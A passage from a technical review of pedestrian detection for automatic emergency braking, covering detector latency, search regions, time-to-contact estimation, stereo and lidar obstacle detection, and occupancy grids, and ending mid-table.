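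In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) measured how a much shorter delay affects detection on driving data. A 33 ms delay lowered a standard detector's score from 47.4 to 43.2. Extrapolating with a Kalman filter raised it to 45.6, and a detector trained to predict ahead reached 46.2, recovering about 71 percent of the loss. The delay lowered the score by 0.5 points for the third of objects that moved least across the image and by 10 points for the third that moved most.

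These scores overstate the problem for emergency braking, because the loss comes mainly from boxes that are slightly out of place. When Sen and colleagues required only a loose overlap with the true box, predicting ahead raised the score by 1.2 points, compared with 4.8 under a strict requirement. A box that is 20 centimetres off still shows that someone is in front of the car. If a car and a person on course to collide both keep their speed and direction, the person also stays at the same angle from the car, so they appear larger but move little across the image. Mostly the distance is then out of date, and the software can correct it using the car's own speed.

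Prediction cannot locate a person who was not in the last image the detector processed. Someone who steps out from behind a parked van stays undetected until the software has finished processing an image that shows them, so the full computing time adds to the delay before the car can brake.

### Running times on a car's computer

Detection time depends heavily on the computer. Peng and colleagues ran an existing six-camera detector, StreamPETR, at 26 results a second on a desktop graphics card but only 2.1 a second on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for vehicles and robots. At that rate, each result takes nearly half a second to produce and remains the latest available for nearly half a second more, so the information can be almost a second old. A car at 50 km/h travels 13 metres in that time, more than its braking distance on a dry road.

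Software that plans the whole drive is slower still. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) reports times for two models that generate the car's trajectory, measured on the same type of in-vehicle computer. A new method cut the time per decision from 1.7 to 0.87 seconds for one model and from 5.1 to 3.7 seconds for the other. Both are still too slow when a person appears one second ahead of the car.

By contrast, a narrower task can run very quickly. In *Toward Deep Representation Learning for Event-Enhanced Visual Autonomous Perception* (2026), a network that estimates time to collision ran in 4.55 ms on an Orin NX, a smaller computer in the same family. The researchers' full three-dimensional detector was so much heavier that they said it would need further optimisation to run on such a device. This is the clearest evidence that a narrower task takes less time, but time to collision is only part of the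 information needed for braking, and the 4.55 ms excludes the time taken by the sensor and the brakes.

Full detection can also be fast. *FastBEVFusion* (2026) combines cameras and lidar to locate and label objects 50 times a second, but it does so on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. SPARK's survey of earlier work mentions carefully optimised lidar detectors that reach 100 results a second if they cover only a small area. Reducing the area is therefore another way to save time, and the detector still labels objects.

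Published running times usually cover the neural network alone. *Lightweight 3D Object Detection via Mamba-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes a walking patrol robot that stops when a pedestrian enters its path. The robot's detector produces about three results a second on an Orin NX, but the reported latency excludes the time needed to read the sensor, transfer the data, make the decision and move the motors. The researchers consider the rate suitable for a slow robot and warn against applying it to faster machines.

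*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested several versions of a driving model with artificial delays, which gives some idea of how much total delay a car can tolerate when it steers continuously. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the models completed at least 92 percent of their routes. With 200 ms, they completed at most 8 percent and collided in at least 83 percent. Emergency braking does not fail this abruptly as delay grows, because it requires one decision rather than continual steering corrections. Each additional millisecond means the car starts braking closer to the person.

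### Computing time and confirmation time

Gehrig and Scaramuzza tried to shorten the exposure and computing times with an event camera. Each of its pixels independently reports a change in brightness, called an event, as soon as it happens, so there is no wait for the next picture. But an object that moves slowly relative to the camera produces few events, so they combined the event camera with an ordinary one that took 20 pictures a second. One neural network analysed each picture in full, and a second used the events between pictures to update the detections.

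This combination registered changes within 0.2 ms, as quickly as a camera taking 5,000 pictures a second, but produced only 4 percent more data than an ordinary car camera taking 45 pictures a second. Over the 50 ms between two pictures, its accuracy held steady or rose slightly, while a detector that used pictures alone lost 10.8 points of accuracy, or 6.4 if it extrapolated each object's motion. It needed thousands of times fewer calculations than the closest competing methods, but the running time improved only 3.7-fold. Gehrig and Scaramuzza expect further gains to require different hardware.

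For a car at 50 km/h, removing a 33 ms wait saves at most 46 centimetres. That can turn an impact at 10 km/h into a stop, but it is a small part of the total. Faster confirmation would save more. If the software needs five independent observations, a sensor that supplies them within a few milliseconds could save over 100 ms. More frequent observations help less when the cause of the doubt persists, as when the person is half hidden behind a car.

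When conditions are poor, confirming a detection takes about two to twenty times as long as computing it with an image detector that runs in 24 to 63 ms. Saving 20 ms of computing by leaving out the label would then shorten the total delay only slightly. With a full three-dimensional detector that produces two results a second, computing is the main delay. It also lengthens confirmation, because a second result takes another half second.

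The useful comparison is how long each system takes to reach an equally reliable decision. Suppose a simple detector takes 10 ms per picture and reports a false target in one picture out of a hundred, while an identifying detector takes 30 ms and does so in one out of ten thousand. If errors in successive pictures are again unrelated, reducing the chance of a false target to one in a hundred million takes four agreeing pictures from the simple detector and two from the identifying one. At 30 pictures a second, the simple detector can brake 110 ms after the first picture and the identifying detector after 63 ms, so the one that is slower per picture brakes first. If identification took 500 ms, its two results would take a second, and the simple detector would brake much sooner.

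The numbers are invented, but they show that a fast detector keeps its advantage only if its false targets are rare or easy to rule out. A manhole cover returns the same strong radar echo every time, so checking that four measurements agree does not rule it out.

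## Choosing where to look

A detector can shorten its computing time by closely examining only part of the sensor data, called the region of interest. This saves the most time with software that tests each possible position separately, as many pedestrian detectors did around 2010. Such software places a person-shaped window on the picture, classifies what is inside, shifts the window a few pixels and repeats, then starts again with a larger window. Each window takes time to process and adds another chance of mistaking a litter bin for a person.

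The system must choose the region quickly and reliably, because the detector never examines anything outside it. The car will not brake for a person outside the region, however good the detector is.

### Using the geometry of the road

People stand on the ground, and their heights fall within a known range. On a flat road, the distance to a person therefore determines how tall they appear in the picture and how far below the horizon their feet are. Let f be the camera's focal length in pixels, H the person's height, h the camera's height above the road and Z the distance:

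height in the picture = f × H / Z

feet below the horizon = f × h / Z

Take a camera that spreads 640 pixels over 48 degrees, as Volvo's first one did, and suppose that its picture has 480 rows and that it points straight ahead from 1.3 metres above the road. Its focal length is 320 / tan 24°, or about 719 pixels. For a person 2 metres tall, in a box 1 metre wide:

| Distance | Height in the picture | Feet below the horizon | Pixels in the box | Share of the picture |
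|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 144 pixels | 93 pixels | 10,300 | 3.4% |
| 40 m | 36 pixels | 23 pixels | 650 | 0.2% |

Given an estimate of where the person might be, the system has to search only 3.4 percent of the picture at 10 metres and 0.2 percent at 40 metres. Given only the distance, it has to search a strip across the full width, which is 30 percent of the picture at 10 metres and 7.5 percent at 40. According to WardsAuto, Volvo's camera could detect objects up to 50 metres ahead, where this person would be 29 pixels tall.

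The geometry also helps when the distance is unknown, because the row where a person's feet appear corresponds to one size of person. Moving a window sized for a person 40 metres away across the whole picture, four pixels at a time, takes about 17,500 steps. Requiring the feet to be in the right row for that size reduces this to 156.

The same rule can be used in reverse to estimate distance from the position of the feet, but the estimate is less accurate farther away. An error of one pixel changes the result by about 10 centimetres at 10 metres and by 1.7 metres at 40 metres. *Pedestrian Emergency Braking in Ten Weeks*, a 2022 paper on a single-camera system, reports that the estimates scattered more with distance in tests with a person standing 5 to 25 metres away, and that this scatter caused problems in the braking tests.

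The rule also assumes a level car on a flat road. If the nose dips by one degree, as it may under braking, everything in the picture moves up by about 12.5 pixels. The software then estimates that a person 40 metres away is more than 80 metres away, but it overestimates the distance to a person 10 metres away by only about 1.5 metres.

Two cameras side by side can measure distance without assuming that the road is flat. In *Identifying and Tracking Pedestrians Based on Sensor Fusion and Motion Stability Predictions*, Musleh, García and colleagues (2010) calculated distance as f × B / d, where f is the focal length, B is the gap between the cameras and d is how many pixels an object shifts from one picture to the other. An upright object shifts by about the same amount from top to bottom, while the road surface shifts less in each row farther away. Their software therefore counted how many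 pixels in each column had the same shift. High counts marked upright objects of any kind, which the system could then examine more closely. The cameras had a range of 30 metres, compared with 80 for the laser scanner on the same car.

### Pointing the camera with another sensor

A laser scanner or radar can supply the distance and direction that the camera lacks. Suppose a laser scanner detects something 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. Software uses the known positions of both sensors on the car to convert this position to the camera's point of view. For the camera described above, the object is 72 pixels left of centre, and a box for a person 2 metres tall is 72 pixels high and 36 wide. The image software examines only that box, usually with a small margin. Akula and colleagues used radar in this way on a golf cart.

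A system can also select a region of interest after it has detected a pedestrian, to help judge the person's attention. The test vehicle in *MODISSA* (2021) detects and tracks pedestrians with lidar alone, then uses their positions to select parts of its panoramic camera images. Lidar is too coarse to show which way a person is looking, but the camera images can.

A system can also use a person's earlier positions to choose where to look. In *Multimodal feedback fusion of laser, image and temporal information*, Huerta, Ferrer and colleagues combined a laser scanner and camera with a tracker that predicted each person's next position. The system checked the image at the predicted positions even when the laser had lost the person. It also rejected image detections whose size did not match the distance measured by the laser. On recorded street scenes, the tracker's predictions raised the share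 of pedestrians found from 79.2 to 84.1 percent, at a rate of one false alarm for every two images.

At the system's speed of seven pictures a second, that rate would mean three or four false alarms every second, far too many for an emergency brake. The image detector was the slowest component, and it still searched the whole picture at every position and size.

### Predicting the vehicle path

The system can also limit its search to people whom the car might hit. To do so, it predicts the vehicle path from the car's speed v and turning rate ω, the angle through which the car turns each second. If both stay constant, the car follows a circle of radius R = v/ω. After t seconds, its position is:

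distance ahead = R sin(ωt)

distance to the side = R (1 − cos(ωt))

A car travelling at 30 km/h and turning at 20 degrees a second follows a curve with a radius of about 24 metres. In two seconds it will be 15.3 metres ahead and 5.6 metres to the side. Software that assumed a straight path would search the wrong strip of road. The strip it should search is as wide as the car, plus a margin.

A driver can change course at any moment, so the car's predicted path becomes less certain further into the future. A car that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² can be 2.5 metres off its predicted path after one second and 10 metres off after two. Lindl, Walchshäusl and Paraschoudis, in *Autonomous Braking for Collision Mitigation Purposes by Means of Multi Sensor Perception*, allowed for this in an experimental BMW. They gave each possible position of the car a probability, highest on the predicted curve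 and falling to zero at the limits of what the car could physically do. They treated the pedestrian's position similarly, basing the probabilities on the sensors' uncertainty. The software calculated the probability of a collision from the overlap between the two distributions, assuming that the pedestrian kept walking straight.

The brakes came on when the remaining distance was shorter than the braking distance and the probability was both above a threshold and rising. The calculation would work for any class of object whose position, size and velocity are known, along with their uncertainties. But the team tested it with simulated pedestrians placed in more than 470 recorded traffic scenes. The test did not account for failures to detect the pedestrians, so the results support the path calculation but do not show how well the sensors work.

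Lindl and colleagues describe an earlier system with a simpler rule, under which the warning area covered only the ground the car would cross in the next second.

### The region of no escape

A search is also useful only beyond a certain distance from the car. Lindl and colleagues credit Kay Fürstenberg with the "region of no escape", an area in front of the car in which a collision with a newly detected pedestrian is unavoidable. For a car that only brakes, the region is as long as the stopping distance, which is 19 metres at 50 km/h on a dry road with a half-second delay. The region is shorter if the driver can steer around the person. Beside the car's path, a collision is rarely certain, because the person may still stop.

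To prevent a collision, a system has to detect a person before they are within the car's stopping distance, but later detection can still reduce the harm. If a person steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car hits them at about 29 km/h instead of 50. Detection makes no difference to the impact speed only within the first 6.9 metres, which the car covers before its brakes take effect, so that distance is the near limit of useful search.

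The BMW team's system, like Toyota's, is designed to brake only once a collision is unavoidable, so it works entirely inside this region.

### Searching where a person could emerge

On a street lined with parked cars, the pedestrian most at risk may still be hidden. *A new approach to urban pedestrian detection for automatic braking* (Broggi, Cerri and colleagues, 2009) describes a system designed for this case. A laser scanner first found places from which a person could emerge, such as the gap between two parked cars or the road behind a stopped bus, and the camera then searched only those places. Other systems looked for every pedestrian ahead and then worked out who was in danger.

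A patent on the same approach, *Apparatus, method for detecting critical areas and pedestrian detection apparatus* (Broggi, Cerri and Jung, 2012), gives the steps:

1. The scanner sweeps a 100-degree arc four times, at 13 milliseconds (ms) a sweep. Software corrects the measurements for the car's own movement and joins neighbouring points into lines.
2. The four sweeps of a stationary object coincide, while those of a moving vehicle form parallel lines. This separates parked vehicles from moving ones.
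3. The software sorts objects by size and shape. Anything small counts as a possible pedestrian, which produces many false candidates.
4. It compares the objects with earlier scans. A person coming out from behind a parked car first appears as a change in the car's outline, because the laser points of the two run together.
5. Stationary objects on the left and right mark the borders of the area that the car may soon reach. The gaps between them, the changed outlines and any new objects become regions of interest.
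6. The software cuts these regions out of the camera image, scales each to 50 by 20 pixels and classifies it as a pedestrian or not.

The system is designed for speeds up to 50 km/h and a range of about 40 metres. A car that needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h therefore has about 1.5 seconds to find and confirm a person who first appears 40 metres ahead. The laser steps took less than 5 ms on a Pentium 4 computer, leaving about 48 ms for the camera before the next scan. In daylight tests, the system found a person emerging from behind a parked vehicle and another already walking in the road. The laser steps also picked out a van leaving a parking space and a cyclist riding past parked cars.

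On average, the method produced less than a quarter as many possible pedestrians as a system that selected them by size alone, which greatly reduces the camera's work. However, the patent does not give the share of real pedestrians that the method found, so it is unclear how many people the narrower search missed. The design also relies on a conventional detector to find pedestrians in plain view.

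Broggi and colleagues claim that the approach also drastically reduces false alarms, making the system reliable enough to control safety equipment whose action cannot be reversed. A related paper, *Scenario-Driven Search for Pedestrians aimed at Triggering Non-Reversible Systems*, describes extensive tests in Italy and Korea on two cars with automatic brakes. The target was ideally zero false detections.

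Checking fewer candidates explains only part of such a reduction. Suppose a system checks 40 candidates in each scan and mistakes one in a thousand for a person. At 19 scans a second, it makes a false detection every 1.3 seconds. With a quarter of the candidates, it makes one every 5.3 seconds, which is still far too often. The rest would have to come from confirming detections over several scans and from ignoring people who are in no danger, such as those on a pavement well away from the car.

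Before anything identifies a pedestrian, the method's laser steps interpret a little of the scene by determining which vehicles are parked and where the gaps are. This is done to simplify the camera's task, and it requires no understanding of signals, rights of way or intentions.

### How the choice goes wrong

When one sensor's detection sets the box that another sensor searches, a small alignment error can move the box off the person. In the example camera, an error of one degree shifts the box by 12.5 pixels. At 10 metres, a person half a metre wide still fits inside a box 1 metre wide. At 40 metres, the same error shifts the box 70 centimetres to the side, and it misses almost the whole person.

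Timing errors have a similar effect. During the 53 ms of a full laser scan in Broggi and colleagues' system, a car at 50 km/h travels 74 centimetres, so the software corrects for the car's movement. The car's pitch also affects the laser. If a scanner half a metre above the road tips down by one degree, its beam hits the road 29 metres ahead. The inventors planned to measure pitch with the camera and an accelerometer, and to suppress laser results that pitch had made unreliable. But a car's nose dips most under braking, so the laser data may be missing just when the driver has reacted to a danger.

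The sensors may also cover different areas. In the recordings that Huerta and colleagues used, the laser covered 100 degrees and the camera 45. Five metres ahead, the laser reached 6 metres to each side and the camera only 2 metres. A system that requires the camera to confirm laser detections would not brake for those outside the camera's view.

People who enter from the side are hardest to keep in a sensor's view when the car is slow. A person on course to collide with the car stays at a constant angle from the car's axis. If the person is moving at right angles to the car, the tangent of that angle is the person's speed divided by the car's. The angle is about 6 degrees for someone walking towards the path of a car at 50 km/h, and 27 degrees for a child running at 10 km/h towards the path of a car at 20 km/h. A camera that covers 24 degrees to each side will not show the child until the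 last moment, if at all.

The same child is 5.6 metres from the meeting point two seconds before the collision, so a search limited to a strip as wide as the car would also miss them. Widening the strip by 5.6 metres on each side would include the child, but it would increase the width from 2 metres to about 13 and remove much of the benefit of limiting the search.

At a junction, before the driver turns the wheel, the calculation predicts that the car will go straight on, so the crossing in the side street lies outside the region of interest. Once the car is turning at 18 km/h on a circle with a 10-metre radius, the point it will reach in two seconds is 29 degrees off its present axis, outside the example camera's view. Lindl and colleagues suggest adding map data and details of the intersection. That could correct the predicted path, but it would also make the braking decision depend on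 knowledge of the scene.

Looking only at places that could hide a pedestrian narrows the search least on streets lined with parked cars, where it matters most. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) points out that every vehicle parked beside the lane creates a potentially relevant hidden space, and that even a small space can conceal a child. If cars stand every 6 metres along both sides of a street, there are about 13 gaps within 40 metres, so the camera has to examine most of the kerb.

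### Searching the whole picture again

Most current detectors run one neural network over the whole picture. The network computes features such as edges and textures once and uses them for every position, so checking another position takes much less computation than it did with a moving window. Fast networks such as FastBEVFusion (2026) leave less reason to exclude parts of the scene. Searching a smaller region still helps on the weaker computers in cars.

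Resolution is now the main constraint. Shrinking the picture saves time but can make distant people too small to detect, as the streaming tests by Li and colleagues showed. A detector can avoid this by processing the whole picture at low resolution and one part of it at full resolution. Halving the picture's width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels. Adding a full-resolution section a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the original picture brings the total to about 31 percent of the original pixels.

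With the example camera, a 2-metre person at 40 metres is 18 pixels tall in the coarse picture and 36 in the detailed section. At 10 metres, the same person is 72 pixels tall in the coarse picture. The detailed section can therefore cover the distant road ahead, while the coarse picture covers people who enter from the side nearby. If the detailed section is aimed at the wrong region and misses a person, the system may still detect them in the coarse picture, though with less detail.

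The same principle applies to combining sensors. In *Detecting Darting Out Pedestrians With Occlusion Aware Sensor Fusion*, Palffy, Kooij and Gavrila (2023) combined radar with a stereo camera to detect people behind parked vehicles. Their method adjusts the expected number and type of detections in each area to match what each sensor can pick up there. A weak or partial detection beside a parked car can then count as evidence of a person, although the same detection on open road might not.

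## Detecting an obstacle without identifying it

Once a system has chosen where to look, it must determine whether anything solid is there. Premise 2 of the argument for braking on detection alone is that the system can do this without identifying the object. Several methods use only geometry: how fast an image grows, whether a surface rises from the road, and which parts of the space ahead are empty.

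### Time to contact from a growing image

The psychologist David Lee proposed in 1976 that drivers could judge when to brake from the growth of an object's image in the eye. Eclipse's *Tau Theory*, part of the documentation for a computer model of driver behaviour, sets out the derivation. Let w be the object's width, Z its distance and v the closing speed. For a distant object:

angle the object fills = w / Z

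rate at which the angle grows = w × v / Z²

angle ÷ rate of growth = Z / v = time to collision

Dividing the angle an object fills by the rate at which that angle grows gives the time to collision, whatever the object's width. A person half a metre wide, 28 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, fills an angle of 1.02 degrees that grows by 0.51 degrees a second, giving two seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the same place fills an angle of 3.7 degrees that grows by 1.8 degrees a second, which also gives two seconds. The calculation does not require the distance, the speed or the class of the object.

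Engineers often call this quantity time to contact because, strictly, it is the time until the object reaches the plane of the camera, so even a lamp post beside the road has one. The result is correct only while the closing speed stays constant. If a car ahead starts to brake, the collision will come sooner than the ratio indicates.

Time to collision is harder to judge for small objects. The eye notices an object's image growing only above a certain rate, and Eclipse uses this minimum to derive the longest time to collision that a driver can perceive. If the minimum rate is 0.003 radians a second, a driver at 50 km/h can perceive the approach of a lorry 2.5 metres wide 7.7 seconds before collision, but that of a person half a metre wide only 3.5 seconds before.

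A camera takes separate pictures, so software compares an object's size in two of them. If S is the later size divided by the earlier one and Δt is the time between the pictures, then:

time to contact = Δt / (S − 1)

Pixel size limits the precision of this estimate. In the example camera from the previous section, a person 1.8 metres tall and 28 metres away is 46 pixels high. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the person's image grows by only 0.8 pixels by the next picture, a thirtieth of a second later. An error of half a pixel in that growth puts the estimated time to collision anywhere between 1.2 and 5.6 seconds. Over ten picture intervals the image grows by 9 pixels, and the same error leaves a range of 1.6 to 1.8 seconds. A reliable estimate therefore takes about a third of a second, the same time needed to measure the person's sideways speed.

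Measuring an object's size in the image more precisely shortens the wait. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *TSTTC*, enlarge or shrink the earlier image of an object by several ratios and select the ratio that gives the best match to the later image. They collected more than 200,000 short sequences to train and test such methods. The sequences show only vehicles, which keep their shape as they approach, whereas a walking person's outline changes with every step.

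### Separating the object from the background

Time to contact does not depend on the object's class, but software has to know which pixels belong to the object before it can measure how fast its image grows. The first camera systems found those pixels by recognizing the object. Dagan, Mano and colleagues, in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, computed time to contact from the size and position of vehicles in the image, so their software had to detect a vehicle first. *Development of a Camera-Based Forward Collision Alert System* describes a similar method, which detects vehicles, tracks them and then measures their change in scale.

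A later patent from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance cameras, removes the recognition step. *Forward collision warning trap and pedestrian advanced warning system* (Rosenbaum, Gurman and Stein, 2016) measures how much a rectangular patch of the picture grows, whatever it contains. In the patent's example, a patch of metal fence grows by 8 percent in half a second, so the time to contact is 0.5 / 0.08, or 6.25 seconds. The car is moving at 4.8 metres per second, so the fence is 30 metres away.

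A patch of empty road also changes in the picture as the car moves forward. The software distinguishes it from an obstacle by how points move down the picture. If the car advances by m, a point y pixels below the horizon moves down by y × m / Z pixels, where Z is the distance remaining to that point after the advance. All points on an upright surface are at about the same distance, so their movement increases in proportion to y. On the road, points lower in the picture are also closer, so their movement increases roughly with the square of y.

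Suppose an obstacle stands 20 metres ahead of the example camera, and the car advances 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. In the image, the foot of the obstacle starts 47 pixels below the horizon and moves down about 3.5 pixels. A point half as far below the horizon moves 1.7 pixels if it is on the obstacle, but only 0.8 pixels if it is on the road behind.

A difference of one pixel is too small to trust at a single point, so the software tracks up to 100 points in the patch. It repeatedly picks two or three at random, works out which surface would explain their movement, and scores that surface by how well the other points fit it. The surface may be road, an upright object, or road below and an upright object above. If road fits best, the system predicts no collision.

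The patent by Rosenbaum and colleagues describes one use of the method as a "trap". The software watches a rectangle one metre wide at the place where the car will be in four seconds, and warns the driver if something upright appears there and the time to contact is short enough. Five overlapping rectangles widen the trap to three metres. The software does not have to recognise the obstacle, and the patent's examples include walls, boxes and the side of a car.

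The distance to a thin object, such as a lamp post, is hard to estimate. Software finds trackable points at corners, but many of the post's apparent corners are places where its edge crosses a horizontal line in the distant background. These points move with the background, so the post seems far away. The inventors address this by tracking whole vertical lines.

The patent also uses the method to check a pedestrian detector. The detector selects a patch, and the movement of the points in it shows whether anything upright is there. If the points in a human shape move like the road surface, the shape is a marking or a shadow, and the system can dismiss it. The inventors consider an independent check especially important if the system will brake as well as warn. They also found that a pedestrian's changing outline makes measurements of its growth very noisy.

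### Surfaces that rise from the road

With two cameras, software can separate an object from the road even when the car is still. It measures how far each point shifts between the left and right pictures, as in the system by Musleh and colleagues. On a flat road, a point y pixels below the horizon shifts by B × y / h pixels, where B is the gap between the cameras and h is their height above the road.

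The French research prototype RESCUE had two cameras mounted 1 metre apart (B) and 1.4 metres above the road (h). A road point 28 pixels below the horizon therefore shifts by 20 pixels between the two images, and one 14 pixels below shifts by 10. If an obstacle stands where the road's shift is 20 pixels, every point on it, from foot to top, also shifts by 20.

For each row of the picture, RESCUE's software counted how many points had each amount of shift. It then plotted the counts with rows running down the page and shifts running across. The road appeared in the plot as a slanting line and each obstacle as a vertical one. The point where the two lines met showed where the obstacle touched the ground, and therefore how far away it was. The method did not require flat ground, because a hilly road appeared as several slanting lines.

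Labayrade, Royere and Aubert (2007), in *Experimental Assessment of the RESCUE Collision Mitigation System*, combined this stereo method with a laser scanner on a Renault Scenic. The software took position and speed from the laser, which measured distance and speed accurately, because the stereo cameras were too imprecise to give a reliable time to collision. But the laser registered the road surface whenever the car pitched forward, so the software used the cameras, which could distinguish road from obstacle, to confirm that the object was real.

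Each object had a certainty score between 0 and 1. The score started at 0, rose by 0.3 whenever both sensors detected the object in the same place, and fell by 0.1 whenever they did not. The system treated the object as real when its score was above 0.7. A new object therefore needed three successive agreements, 26 milliseconds (ms) apart, to be confirmed, and could then persist through a few missed measurements. The speed estimate for a stationary obstacle came within 5 percent of the true value after 115 ms.

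The car braked fully when a confirmed object overlapped the path the car would cover in the next second and the time to collision fell to one second. Labayrade and colleagues chose one second because they took it as the average driver's reaction time, so a driver who had not yet reacted could no longer prevent the crash. Brake pressure began to build after 120 ms, and a car approaching a stationary obstacle lost about 10 metres per second (36 km/h) before impact.

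### How RESCUE performed

The team ran 16 scenarios ten times each, in daylight, at 22 to 40 km/h. Nine scenarios required braking. The obstacles were a pedestrian figure, a cyclist, cars and a box about half a metre on each side. In one scenario, a catapult threw the pedestrian figure into the lane at 2 metres per second, so that it reached the middle of the lane when the car was 11 metres away.

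In the 90 tests that required braking, the system responded on time in 82 (at a time to collision between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds), late in 7 (between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds) and not at all in 1. In the 70 tests that required no braking, such as following another car or steering around an obstacle, it raised one false alarm.

The team then drove 737 km on public roads around Paris in sun, cloud and rain, with the automatic braking switched off, and counted each time the software called for it:

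| Type of road | Distance | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 403 km | 0 |
| Other main roads | 78 km | 0 |
| Rural roads | 116 km | 0 |
| Towns | 140 km | 2 |

This is good evidence for premise 2, because the system used no classes and the causes of its errors are known. It missed one test because low sun dazzled the cameras. The late responses came from the cameras' narrow field of view and from noise in the predicted path. The false alarm on the test track occurred when the software confused the car it was following with a parked one and calculated the wrong speed. A label would not have prevented that, since both objects were cars. One of the two false alarms in town was the same kind of error. The other came from a phantom object that the stereo cameras registered on an uphill stretch. A detector for people or vehicles would probably have found nothing there.

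Ninety tests are too few to establish how reliable the system was. Even if it failed to brake 5 percent of the time, it would have about a one in eighteen chance of failing in at most one of the 90 tests. False alarms are the greater problem. Labayrade and colleagues wrote that the false alarm rate had to fall about a thousandfold before ordinary drivers could use the system.

RESCUE also excluded low objects from its definition of an obstacle. Its laser scanned a level plane 42 centimetres above the ground, and the team counted a response to anything lower than 40 centimetres as a false alarm. A person lying in the road would usually be below the beam, and because the car braked only when both sensors agreed, it probably would not have braked.

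### Maps of occupied space

A braking system can also represent the road ahead without dividing it into separate objects. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and assigns each one a probability of being occupied. A lidar beam that returns from 28 metres away is evidence that the cell at that distance is occupied and that the cells before it are empty, but it provides no information about the cells beyond.

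The system combines evidence about a cell by multiplying odds. Suppose the odds that a cell is occupied start out even, and a return is four times as likely from an occupied cell as from an empty one. One return raises the odds to 4 to 1, and three independent returns raise them to 64 to 1, a probability of 98 percent. A beam that passes through the cell lowers the odds. To decide whether to brake, the system checks whether the vehicle's path crosses cells that are probably occupied.

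Early grids used fixed rules of this kind. In current research, neural networks learn to fill in the grid, including parts that the sensors measured poorly. *Semi-Supervised Vision-Centric 3D Occupancy World Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a common format with 200 by 200 by 16 cells, each 40 centimetres across. The grid extends 40 metres ahead of the car, behind it and to each side. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within that distance from about 78 km/h. A standing person fills a column one or two cells wide and four or five high. Cells of this size are too coarse to distinguish a steel plate from a low box.

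The networks usually also assign a class to each occupied cell, but presence and class are separate outputs. For indoor scenes, *LegoOcc++* (2026) trains the geometry on labels that indicate only whether a cell is occupied. Researchers value the grids partly because they can represent objects that belong to no standard class. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) gives overturned vehicles and fallen rubble as examples.

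Carmakers have adopted the idea too. A trade article from about 2023, 42how's *Will Avatr's Updated GAEB Outperform Traditional AEB Systems?*, reports that the AITO M5 had a general-obstacle network from Huawei and that an update would add general-obstacle emergency braking to the Avatr 11.

### What the networks miss

In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) give an example in which their camera-based network detected a box on the road but labelled it a motorcycle. A car that braked for any cell the network marked as occupied, whatever the label, would still have stopped.

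Overall, the network also seems better at detecting that something is present than at identifying it. Its score is the volume that the prediction and the truth share, divided by the total volume they cover. It scored 46.8 percent for distinguishing occupied from empty space, but only 16.8 percent on average across the classes and 0.44 percent for people.

These scores do not show that the network detected people it failed to label. Most of the occupied volume in a street is road, buildings and vegetation, so a network could miss every pedestrian and still score close to 46.8 percent. To test premise 2, researchers would have to take the cells that people fill and count how many of them the network marked as occupied, under any label.

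Zhang and colleagues also built a method for flagging unfamiliar objects. It examines only the cells that the network has marked as occupied and gives every other cell the lowest possible score. This improves its results, but the method cannot flag an object whose cells the network has marked as empty. *ProOOD* (2026) finds that such networks are overconfident about unseen objects, and *Dr.Occ* (2026) describes the problem of rare classes as largely unaddressed. Networks also have difficulty when the camera or place changes. *OccAny* (2026) trains one network to work with unfamiliar cameras and cities, but it still performs substantially worse than networks trained with full labels on the kind of data they will be used on.

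These grids can also be slow to compute. Zhang and colleagues' network processes nine pictures a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, or about 110 ms per picture. The object detectors discussed earlier label everything they find in 24 to 63 ms.

### Learning what blocks the path

A grid used for braking has to distinguish obstacles from the road, which is also solid. In *TriO* (2026), Sykora, Biswas and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto train a network to predict, for any point in space, whether something is there, whether it would block the car, and how it is moving. Their network builds on earlier work such as *UnO* (2024), which learned to forecast occupied space from unlabelled lidar recordings.

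The training labels come from geometry. For lidar, the software fits a small plane to each patch of ground and measures how far each point rises above it. For the camera, an existing depth model estimates the distance and slope of the surface at each pixel. The software normally uses the lidar result, but uses the camera result where the lidar result is uncertain, such as for small objects close to the ground. Nobody has to mark or name the obstacles, although the depth model's training included some human annotation.

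Sykora and colleagues tested the geometric labels on recordings of unusual objects in the road, including a chair, a ball and a bag, and compared them with models that search an image for whatever a written prompt names. The geometric labels detected more of the objects, with a recall of 79.9 percent. The best text-prompted model reached 59.5 percent, even though the researchers had looked through the scenes and named the objects in its prompts.

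The advantage was smaller once the network had been trained on the labels. Recall was 71.3 percent with the geometric labels and 68.8 percent with those from the best text-prompted model. Average precision, which also accounts for false detections, differed more, at 81.6 and 72.3 respectively. All these results are for a network trained on one set of recordings and tested on another made with different sensors.

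The recordings label individual lidar points, and a system can detect a chair without registering every point on it. A recall of 71.3 percent therefore does not necessarily mean that the car overlooked three objects in ten, which would be poor for an emergency brake. The researchers did not connect the network to a brake, so the share of objects for which a car would have stopped is unknown.

### Checking a radar target for edges

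Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan put the case for detection without identification most directly, and built a working brake to support it. In their golf cart, the camera only has to confirm that something is present where the radar has found a target. The process has four steps:

1. The radar software keeps targets up to 25 metres ahead, merges echoes that seem to come from one object, and tracks the result. A target counts once it has appeared in three successive radar updates.
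2. The software calculates where a column 2.2 metres tall at the target's position would appear in the picture, and cuts out that region with a margin of 22 pixels.
3. A standard edge detector marks the pixels in the region where brightness changes sharply. If they make up at least 2.5 percent of the region, the camera has confirmed the target.
4. If the target is 3 to 25 metres away and the time to collision is below 3.5 seconds, a motor pulls the brake pedal by a chain.

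The edge check needs no training data and no graphics processor. To measure its accuracy, the first author labelled 317 regions from the team's drives according to whether they contained an obstacle. Akula and colleagues report results for the threshold they used and for a stricter one:

| | 2.5% edges (used) | 8% edges |
|---|---|---|
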